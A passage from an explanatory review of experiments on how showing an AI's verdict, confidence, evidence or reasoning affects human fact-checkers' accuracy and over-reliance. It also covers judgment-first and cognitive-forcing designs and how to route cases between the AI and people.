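When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, people shown that number were right about 79% of the time, so the system does slightly better by labelling the statement "true" itself. When the AI put the chance at 57%, people were right about 64% of the time and the AI 57%, so a person should decide.

The shape of the curve also determines how precise the number should be. The curve was bowl-shaped, lowest near the middle and rising towards both ends. With this shape, people do better on average if they see 30% on half the statements and 70% on the other half than if they see 50% on all of them. This is the value-of-information argument applied to real people's accuracy instead of an ideal reasoner's. Agarwal and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the whole curve has this shape, so they concluded that the system should always show the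 exact probability on statements that people decide.

An ideal reasoner's curve would also never fall below the AI's accuracy, because the reasoner could always follow the AI. The participants' curve fell below the AI's accuracy whenever the AI's probability was under 33% or over 69%. More information helped them, as the theory predicts, but they did not use it well.

### What each part of the policy gains

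The second stage compared the arrangement chosen from the curve with four others. The last column of the table gives the average human time per statement, counting zero for statements that the AI decided.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's number | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's number | 72.3% | 44.6 |
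| People decide everything and see one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its number | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its number | 74.9% | 20.0 |

GPT-4o alone was right on 73.3% of statements. The last arrangement, which the researchers had predicted would be best, was 1.6 percentage points more accurate. People therefore contributed something, although they were less accurate than the AI when they worked unaided.

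Showing the AI's confidence helps less when the AI also decides some cases itself. When people decided every case, showing it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about added another 2.6. Letting the AI decide those cases without showing its confidence on the others raised accuracy by 5.8 points over unaided people. Showing its confidence on the remaining cases then added 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

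A confidence figure such as 45% or 60% gives a checker very little to go on. The figure is most useful when the AI is confident, but the AI decides those cases better by itself. The result therefore strongly supports showing the verdict and its confidence where a person has to make every decision, as the law or an employer may require. It gives little support to either side where the AI can decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to people.

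This may also explain why showing the verdict did not significantly raise accuracy in the Google DeepMind comparison of displays. That comparison covered only sentences the AI was unsure about, roughly the range where Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI's number added almost nothing.

The experiment also supports showing confidence along with the label, at least in a coarse form. The three-value signal ("probably false", "uncertain" or "probably true") did as well as the exact number. The researchers also calculated which display would make people agree with the AI most often, whether or not it was right, and found that it was a two-way signal that hides the degree of confidence. A designer who wants people to judge accurately, rather than just agree with the AI, should therefore show how sure the AI is.

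The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys, and not on its wording or on which other cases the system has automated. The predictions from the first stage came within 1.6 points of the results for all five arrangements. The one clear miss on a new arrangement was that people who worked without the AI's number did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. Showing the number added 3.5 points, compared with a predicted 6.2.

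### Too little weight on the AI, and less effort

These participants followed the AI too little, whereas the concern in other experiments in this field is mostly that people follow it too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the cause of this under-reliance by comparing how far people's answers moved with their own information and with the AI's number against how far an ideal reasoner's would have moved. People gave the AI's number about the right weight, but gave far too much weight to what they had found or believed themselves. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

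Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting the small remaining neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. An ideal reasoner with the same information would have gained 2.2 points. Agarwal and other colleagues had earlier found a different pattern among radiologists, who judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

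The other half of the premise, that seeing a verdict does not reduce people's effort, also failed. When the AI's probability of "true" was above 75%, people who could see it spent about seven seconds less on the statement than people who could not. The difference was four seconds when the probability was below 25%, and only one second in between. People who could see the probability also opened the Google link and used other outside sources less often.

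The damage was modest, however. By the researchers' estimate, the information people gathered for themselves became clearly worse only on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where its chance of leading to the right answer by itself fell by 2.7 percentage points. Both parts of the premise therefore failed in this experiment, but showing the number still made people more accurate.

Openness also has a practical advantage, since exaggerating the AI's confidence would help only until people noticed. Because people respond too weakly, a designer might exaggerate by, for example, showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7%, almost as high as under the best policy, if people took the inflated numbers at face value. But people who get feedback would eventually learn what an inflated 100% means, and accuracy would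 then fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest numbers.

A system could instead ask people for their own probability and combine it with the AI's by formula, which would avoid the errors people make in weighing the two. The researchers built such a combination from the answers of people who had seen the AI's probability. It was right on 75.3% of statements, against 74.9% for automating the confident cases and showing the probability on the rest. In this task, then, a better way of combining the two judgments would have added almost nothing.

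### A stronger AI

GPT-4o was only a few points more accurate than the people it was helping, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They did not need new participants, because they could combine the curve V(x) they had already measured with Sol's probabilities. The results below are predictions that assume people would respond to a given number from Sol as they did to the same number from GPT-4o.

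| | GPT-4o, no web | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's number | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its number on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People who have to make every decision should do far better if they see Sol's confidence, since unaided people were right on only about 69% of statements. They would still do worse than Sol alone, because they would keep overruling it on statements where its confidence is very high. The best policy would send about one statement in seven to people, but this would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

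Sol is probably more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers examined 20 statements where its verdict differed from the database's label, and judged the label wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If this holds generally, the doubtful statements passed to people will often have bad labels, which makes it harder to estimate how much those people help.

The experiment differs from the fact-checking tools described earlier in three ways that limit what it can show. Participants without the AI's number had to search for themselves, so no group saw evidence that the AI had selected. The number also came without any reasoning. A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive than "81%" alone would, which may be why these participants relied on the AI too little while readers of GPT-3.5's explanations relied on it too much. Finally, participants learned the right answer seconds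 after each judgment, as few working checkers do, and that feedback probably helped them decide how much to trust the number.

### The verdict on the screen, the evidence one click away

A designer can also show the verdict and make the evidence easy to reach. Warren, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment with 208 people on Prolific. Each person saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, had judged each claim based on two short documents.

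The screen always showed the AI's verdict and a certainty percentage. The two documents were on the same page, in boxes that opened with a click. One group also saw the reasons for the verdict, a second saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. People had five minutes per claim.

The AI was right on half of the claims. People chose to use its prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation did not significantly change either rate. If the same rates held for an AI that was right on 80% of claims, people would use about 66 predictions per 100 claims, and 89% of those would be right. They would decline to use about 13 of the 20 wrong predictions and 21 of the 80 right ones.

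In all, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies where the AI's answers linked to outside web pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more because the documents were on the same page, and possibly because fact-checking felt more serious than answering ordinary questions. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. A written explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading, even though the documents were one click away.

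*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that people also went along with the AI less often when they said they had used the documents (50% of decisions) than in the other decisions (64%). This does not show that reading made them sceptical, because some people read the documents because they already had doubts. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

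The researchers chose the claims so that a high certainty score was as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones. People still used 63% of the verdicts with a score above 50% and 47% of those with a lower score. This was a sensible way to respond to the score, but because the score was uninformative in this experiment, the study cannot show whether an informative one would have helped them.

The study also cannot show what would happen if the verdict were hidden, because all three groups saw it and there is no unaided group to compare with the 36% figure. The comparison is harder still because people chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research" instead of judging whether a claim was true. Without a prediction on the screen, the first option has no meaning. The second is neither right nor wrong about the claim, so a person could avoid every mistake by always picking it, without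 ever finishing a check.

The researchers chose this wording after a pilot in which they asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In the first three sessions, participants often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation, because they could answer without them. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention to the AI, and two further sessions suggested that this had worked. Three people are too few for a general conclusion, but the pilot suggests that a visible verdict need not stop people from reading the documents when they are asked about the claim itself and have time. A proper test would ask people to judge the same claims true or false with the same two documents, and show the AI's verdict to only half of the participants.

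## The case for asking for a human judgment before revealing the verdict

An assistant can also withhold its verdict until the checker has recorded an answer. This judgment-first design shows the same content as a full display, but in a different order. Its supporters hope that people who have already worked out an answer will treat the AI as a second opinion instead of starting from its conclusion.

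### One claim, two answers

In the green lakes example, the checker sees the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", the rest of the chatbot's answer, and a few quotations about phosphorus and nitrogen. The checker answers "accurate", perhaps with a confidence rating, and the system locks that answer before showing the AI's verdict, such as "inaccurate, 70%", and its reasoning. The checker can then go back to the quotations and keep or replace the first answer. The system stores both the first and final answers.

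Because checkers lock in their first answer before they see the AI's verdict, the verdict cannot influence that answer, although the AI may still have chosen the quotations they read. The first answer is, in effect, the one they would have given if shown only the evidence. A team that regrets revealing the verdict can therefore go back to the first answers, having lost only some time. This works only if checkers take the first answer seriously, and those who know a verdict is coming may be tempted to enter a quick guess and wait for it.

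Storing two answers also makes it possible to count what the verdict did to each person's judgment:

final accuracy = first accuracy + (answers corrected − answers spoiled) ÷ number of claims

In an invented example, a checker who is right 70% of the time works through 1,000 claims with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| | Claims | Checker switches on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and AI both right | 600 | 0 | no change |
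| Checker wrong, AI right | 200 | 120 | 120 corrected |
| Checker right, AI wrong | 100 | 30 | 30 spoiled |
| Checker and AI both wrong | 100 | 0 | no change |

The checker ends with 700 + 120 − 30 = 790 right answers, which is 90 more than before the reveal but ten fewer than the AI would have got alone. If the verdict had been on the screen from the start, nobody would know what the checker would have answered without it. Researchers could compare the 79% average with that of an unaided group, but they couldn't tell that the verdict had led the checker to give up 30 right answers.

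The last row of the table shows a weakness of the design. When the checker and the AI make the same mistake, seeing the AI's verdict reassures the checker, who then has no reason to look again.

### Advice, medicine and forensics

Psychologists who study how people take advice have long used the same sequence. A person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The usual measure of the adviser's influence is

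weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

A checker who first puts the chance that a claim is true at 60%, sees the AI's estimate of 90% and settles on 70% has given the advice a weight of one third. People in these experiments tend to move less than halfway, so they usually give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

A person giving a true-or-false answer can't move partway toward the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* therefore defines reliance as the share of disagreements on which the person ends up with the AI's answer. In the invented example, the checker switched on 150 of 300 disagreements, so reliance was 50%. If the person and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI.

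Forensic science gives a reason to think the order matters. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a photograph of a culprit with three faces that a recognition system had supposedly picked out. They rated the face with a high confidence score as looking most like the culprit, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. A forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking guards against this kind of influence by having examiners study and document the trace evidence before they see anything that might sway them.

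The claim that judging first also improves the final answer comes largely from medicine. Doctors often make diagnostic mistakes because they put the facts together badly, not because they lack knowledge. Medical researchers have tried interrupting doctors at the moment of decision with checklists, compulsory pauses, or a request to rule out an alternative. Some studies found that these interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

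### The cognitive forcing experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation may only add to that impression. If so, a better explanation would not help much, and the tool would have to make people think.

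They recruited 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task showed a photograph of a meal. People had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and the similarity in flavour for each. Buçinca and colleagues compared six arrangements:

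- People worked without AI.
- The suggestion and its explanation appeared at once.
- The suggestion and explanation appeared at once, with a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure.
- The suggestion and explanation appeared only if people clicked a button to ask for them.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their choice.
- People waited 30 seconds, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

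The last three are the forcing designs. The researchers expected the version that asks for a judgment first to work by making people curious, since those who found that the AI disagreed with them would want to know why.

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two displays that gave the suggestion at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have chosen better alone. The test compared the three forcing designs together against the two ordinary ones, so the main result does not isolate the effect of judging first. Some of the reduction may have come from the 30-second wait or the button.

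People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People found these designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. An employer can require annotators to use an unpopular tool, but an editor checking a manuscript can close it. Ratings are also a poor way to choose between designs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort, but people thought questions about what would happen if a step changed were more helpful.

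Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more if they were high in need for cognition, a stable personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A design meant to make people think therefore gave the most help to people who already enjoy thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in this trait also gained more from explanations that came without a recommendation, so switching to an evidence-only display may not close the gap.

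### Does judging first help people choose between the two answers?

In an online experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within a set period, based on the defendant's charge, criminal history and demographic details. Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw an algorithm's recommendation with these details. The other predicted first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, false alarms or missed cases.

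*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed the data and separated two ways of losing accuracy. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

An invented example shows the difference between relying on an AI the wrong amount and relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a checker and an AI disagree on 100 sentences. On 60 of these, about well-documented subjects, the AI is right 48 times. On the other 40, about local matters, the AI is right 16 times and the checker 24 times. The checker does best by following the AI on the first group and their own judgment on the second, which gives 48 + 24 = 72 right answers. A checker who follows the AI 90 times can expect at most 66, even if the 10 exceptions are all local sentences, and the six lost answers are reliance loss. A checker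 who follows it 60 times but picks the sentences at random gets about 53 right. That checker relies on the AI the right amount but still loses 19 answers, all through poor discrimination.

In the re-arrest data, people who judged first had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the recommendation immediately, for both the probabilities and the yes-or-no predictions, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Judging first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them recognise the cases where the algorithm's judgment was better than theirs. Recognising those cases matters more for a fact-checker. A general warning can make people more or less willing to follow an AI, but to know which verdict to reject, they need to know about the claim, the sources or the AI's weaknesses.

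The reanalysis is only suggestive. Its method requires an unaided answer for each case, but in the design as the reanalysis describes it, only the judgment-first group gave one. The other group's unaided answers must have come from another source or been estimated, which makes this comparison of the two orders less reliable than an ordinary comparison of final accuracy, which showed no clear difference.

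### What 51 changes of mind reveal

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recorded people's judgments before and after showing them an AI's verdict. Each of 124 people read three short news extracts about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, without knowing the source. They labelled each extract left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they saw the extract again with GPT-4o's label and explanation, and gave a new label and confidence rating. Half the people saw a one-sentence explanation, and half saw three points. The experiment produced 372 pairs of judgments.

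The reference label for each extract was the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to its publisher. This convention can mislabel an extract, since a left-leaning newspaper can print a neutral paragraph. Two trained researchers who labelled the same 60 extracts matched the reference on 90% and 82% of them.

After the reveal, people's agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76% where the model's label matched the reference and fell from 26% to 18% where it didn't. These changes cancelled out, so people matched the reference 47% of the time both before and after. The table groups their decisions by what they did after the reveal.

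| | Model matched the reference | Model diverged from it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the reference label | 16 | 3 |
| Switched away from the reference label | 1 | 18 |
| Switched between two other labels | 2 | 11 |
| Kept the first label | 165 | 156 |
| Total | 184 | 188 |

Of the 51 switches, 42 were to the model's label. Nineteen of the 51 brought a person into agreement with the reference, and another 19 took a person out of agreement with it.

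The figures can also be used as a rough test of whether people could tell when to accept the model's label. People's first labels differed from the model's in 144 cases. They switched to the model's label in 16 of the 59 cases where it matched the reference (27%), and in 26 of the 85 where it did not (31%). So people who had judged first were no more likely to adopt the model's label when it matched the reference. The rates are imprecise because there were so few switches, but the result is consistent with the reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment.

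Confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on average. The increase was almost the same whether the model matched the reference (0.46) or diverged from it (0.45). People therefore became more confident in labels that were no better when judged against the reference. Some of the increase may come from reading the extract a second time, since no group reread it without the AI.

People changed 20% of their labels after reading the longer, three-point explanation and 8% after reading the one-sentence version. Of those who had disagreed with the model, 42% adopted its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the shorter one. Wang and colleagues generated the two versions separately, and the model's label differed between them for eight of the 60 extracts, but the difference in people's responses remained when those extracts were left out. Answering first evidently does not protect people from being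 swayed by a fuller argument, whether or not the argument is good.

Because everyone judged first, the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed the model more if they had seen its label before judging. Political leaning is also more open to interpretation than the vitamin C content of strawberries. In fact-checking, a person who disagrees with the AI can often settle the matter by returning to a source, so revealing the verdict could lead to better corrections there. This experiment and the ones on meals and re-arrest did not test judgment-first checking of factual claims.

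### Where forcing has failed

The most direct failure comes from psychiatry, where Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged the risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This fits the uneven benefit in the experiment on meals, but it matters more because a consistently biased AI repeats the same kind of mistake.

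Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from a different kind of forcing, which required people to reply in writing to a warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices. Without protection, participants went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either. This does not support the idea that more effort means more protection, but with 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Typing a reply to a warning also demands less than committing to an answer.

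Wider surveys of the field are also cautious. *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by de Brito Duarte and Campos, warns that forcing may reduce some biases and worsen others. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing increased automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. It also notes that doctors grow tired of alerts. A checker who must lock in an answer 200 times a day could start doing so without reading, but the experiments described here were too short to show this.

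A gentler version is to show people the AI's suggested solution with only part of its explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 others correcting spelling and grammar. People who saw a partial explanation followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw none, but a complete explanation worked better still. Forcing people to fill in gaps is therefore not always better than giving them what they need to check the answer.

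### Time and stubbornness

Judgment-first checking takes at least as long as checking from evidence alone, because checkers do that first. At the rates Si and colleagues measured, checking 1,000 claims from evidence alone would take about 42 hours. The reveal would bring the total to about 45 hours if it added as little time as adding GPT-3.5's explanation to the passages did, or about 58 hours if checkers read the explanation as carefully as people who were given only the explanation. Confidence-based routing would shorten the work here too.

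People can also end up defending their first answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that when an AI's advice on prioritising patients matched psychologists' own judgment, they trusted it more and accepted it more often. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unrequested advice if it contradicts their first idea. In the news experiment, people kept their own label in most cases where the model disagreed.

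Whether this stubbornness does harm depends on who is right. In the invented example with 1,000 claims, a checker who never switched would get 700 right, while one who always switched would get 800. If the accuracy figures were reversed, the checker who never switched would do better. Asking for a judgment first is therefore safer when the AI is often wrong than when it is usually better than the checker. With a strong AI, the delay may mainly give people a mistaken answer to stick to.

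### Which answer to keep

When the system records a person's answers both before and after they see the AI's verdict, someone has to decide which one counts. The first is the obvious choice for auditing the AI or building a dataset that will later test it, for the same reason that people often label such data blind. There is also a case for using the first answer where the AI may be biased. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. If they had been asked to decide before seeing the recommendation, their unbiased decisions would still have been on record. Decisions also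 stayed unbiased when the same system only flagged features of the case instead of recommending an action, so the wording of the AI's output may be easier to change than the order.

For a decision that someone has to act on, the answer given after seeing the verdict is better than the first if more answers switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A team can check this by having specialists determine whether a few hundred claims are true, then counting both kinds of switch. In the news experiment the two were equal, so ignoring the second answer would not have reduced accuracy.

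Disagreement can also help decide which claims a second person should check. In the invented example, the checker and the AI initially disagree on 300 claims, and a second checker could review only those. The remaining 700 would still include the 100 claims that both got wrong, an error rate of about 14%.

Finally, a system can combine the human's and the AI's estimates by formula, which requires a human estimate that the AI has not influenced. If true and false claims are equally common, and the two estimates are calibrated and rest on separate information, their odds can be multiplied. If a checker puts the probability that a claim is true at 60% and the AI puts it at 90%, their odds are 3 to 2 and 9 to 1, and multiplying them gives 27 to 2, or about 93%. But the checker and the AI have usually read the same quotations, so this result would be too high, and a team would need claims with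 known answers to work out by how much.

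## Which part of the display causes over-reliance?

Most of the experiments described so far compare whole displays, so when people follow a wrong explanation, it is hard to tell whether the reasoning or the verdict persuaded them. Jain and colleagues examined this more closely by giving different groups different parts of one assistant's output and comparing each group with people who had no assistant.

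### Ten groups, one assistant

The researchers recruited people for 256 hours of rating in each of the ten groups, with each person in only one group. Participants were paid by the hour for one-hour sessions and could take part up to three times. A short tutorial explained why mistakes in chatbot answers matter, and participants had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before starting. The researchers asked them to spend more time on fewer sentences.

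People rated each sentence and said how confident they were in the rating. All ten groups could research the sentence online. Nine of them also saw the assistant's output in a blue box above the sentence, while the tenth had no assistant. Any over-reliance occurred despite warnings. The tutorial told people that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, the box repeated this, and any verdict carried the words "could be incorrect".

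The results cover 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the kind a routing system would leave to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, while people working alone were right on 67.3%.

The table lists all ten arrangements. Participants who saw quotations also saw the search results they came from, and those who saw reasoning also saw the quotations and search results. Entries that are ranges or begin with "about" are calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

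| What the group saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations (evidence-only) | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning | 67–71% |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence score | 67–71% |
| Verdict | 67–71% |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 68% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 67–71% |
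| Two opposed outputs, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | 64.9% |

The evidence-only display was the only one that significantly improved accuracy over working alone (p = .023). The opposed outputs were the only form of help with which people were less accurate than when working alone, and that difference was not significant.

The six-point gain from evidence is larger than the gain from search results alone, even though the assistant only selects and quotes passages from those results. That selection may have saved people from reading a lot of irrelevant text, but the difference between these two groups was not significant either.

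The evidence-only display significantly beat only two of the others, the verdict with a confidence score (p = .043) and the opposed outputs (p = .003). It did not significantly beat a full display, with or without the score, so the experiment does not establish that removing the reasoning and verdict makes people more accurate overall. The paper also gives two figures for unaided accuracy, 67.3% and, in the caption of the chart with these results, 69.3%. The higher figure would shrink the gain from evidence to four points, but 67.3% is probably right because it matches the separate scores for the sentences that the AI judged correctly and incorrectly.

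### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Those separate scores show differences that the totals don't. The AI's verdict was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111.

| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence-only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 78% | about 53% |
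| Full display, with or without score | 84–86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | about 69% | about 58% |

People with a full display did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Compared with people working alone, those using the version without a confidence score would, on 100 sentences like these, get about eight more right where the AI is right and about six fewer right where it is wrong. The two effects almost cancel, so the full display's overall accuracy looks unremarkable.

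Showing only the evidence helped people less than the full display when the AI's verdict was correct, and it did not reduce their accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose by 2.5 points, but the increase was not significant, so it doesn't show that quotations helped people catch the AI's errors. On the sentences the AI misjudged, people who saw only the evidence were right nearly two thirds of the time, while people who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right less than half the time.

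Three displays did significant harm on the AI's mistakes, which is Jain and colleagues' test of over-reliance, and all three contained the verdict:

- evidence, reasoning and verdict
- the same with a confidence score
- the verdict with a confidence score but no evidence or reasoning

The verdict alone did not meet the criterion for over-reliance, and neither did the two displays that gave reasoning without a verdict. Jain and colleagues concluded that people tend to over-rely on a verdict when it appears with another part of the AI's output.

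### Verdict, reasoning or confidence score?

The regression behind this conclusion gives some idea of how firm it is. It estimates how each display changes the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Unaided people were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI misjudged, so their odds were 0.615 ÷ 0.385, or about 1.6. A coefficient β multiplies the odds by e to the power β:

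new odds = old odds × e^β

The full display without a confidence score had a coefficient (β) of −0.768, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.46. That lowers the odds to 0.74 and accuracy to about 43%. Working back from the display's overall accuracy gives 45% to 48%, so the table uses "about 45%" as a compromise. The coefficient was −0.636 for the full display with a score and −0.356 for the verdict with a score.

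The verdict with a score had a coefficient of −0.356 (p = .042). The coefficients for the other three displays also pointed towards harm, ranging from −0.343 to −0.172, but none was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value among them was just above .054. Falling on opposite sides of the conventional .05 limit is a poor reason to treat these as different kinds of display. The experiment cannot establish whether adding a score to a bare verdict makes people rely on it more.

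The evidence about combining reasoning with a verdict is better. Neither had a coefficient stronger than −0.343 without the other, but together they reached −0.768. If the groups' estimates are about equally precise, that gap is more than two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is still unclear whether reasoning and verdict reinforce each other. If each had a coefficient of −0.34 and the effects added up, the total would be −0.68, close to the observed −0.768. Two separate, modest effects, each too small for this experiment to detect, could therefore explain the result.

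Hiding the verdict made a difference even when the reasoning was still on the screen, which is a little surprising because the reasoning usually reveals the verdict. In the strawberry example, the assistant's explanation ends by calling the fruit a good source of vitamin C, so a reader can tell that the assistant judged the claim accurate. Perhaps people pay more attention to whether the conclusion follows when they have to draw it themselves. The label may also let people skip the explanation and still feel that someone has checked the claim. The experiment did not record what people read, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

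The confidence score had no consistent effect. Harm from the AI's mistakes was slightly lower when the score was added to the full display and slightly higher when it was added to a bare verdict, but both differences are small enough to be noise. The scores on these mistakes were all between 50% and 62%, so people who saw them followed wrong verdicts even though the stated confidence was low.

Other experiments also find that explanations persuade people even when the AI's answer is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation when users could not check the answer. Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, correct or not. Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), found that explanations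 increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues' finding about sources supports evidence-only displays less than it first seems to. As *Show me the evidence* points out, Kim and colleagues had vetted the linked sources for accuracy and quality, and people seldom opened them. A link to a reputable site may have lent credibility without anyone reading the page. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, put unvetted quotations directly on the screen.

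Explanations did not increase over-reliance in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but this may not be a counterexample, because everyone in it saw the verdict and could open the source documents. The closest comparison in Jain and colleagues' data is between the verdict with a score and the full display with a score. Adding evidence and reasoning did more harm (−0.636 against −0.356), but that difference is also too small to be sure of. Sun adds that participants' comments suggest they often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Jain and colleagues' participants were misled even with quotations on the same screen as the full display, so having the evidence nearby is evidently not enough. Warren and colleagues also asked people whether to use the AI's prediction, and that wording may have made them more suspicious of it than people who only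 rated a sentence.

### Two opposed arguments

The display with two opposed outputs comes from research on AI safety through debate, the idea that a person can judge a hard question by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. In Jain and colleagues' version, the two sides do not respond to each other. Each is a complete output with search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict, but no confidence score.

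When the model's confidence was 62% or lower, at least 38% of its valid runs had reached the minority verdict, so the researchers could show the best-rated run for each side without asking the model to argue for a verdict it had rejected. This avoids one problem with Si and colleagues' two-sided display, in which GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to follow the instruction to argue the opposite side.

The display did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either. On the sentences the AI judged correctly, people were right about 69% of the time, slightly less than with no assistance. Si and colleagues' two-sided display had a similar drawback. Jain and colleagues suggest their display did poorly because they had not trained the model to make the best case for each side, and because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have stopped reading it.

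The kind of question may be another reason. A true-or-false claim has only two possible answers, so seeing a case for each doesn't help a person choose between them unless one case is visibly weaker. When a question has many possible answers, seeing two of them narrows the choice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each, on 191 questions about which the model was unsure. The questions included difficult science problems, long texts to read, and conversations in which someone might be lying. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which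 was not significant. So people did not over-rely on the two answers in the strict sense, but they did not get much better at catching the model's mistakes either.

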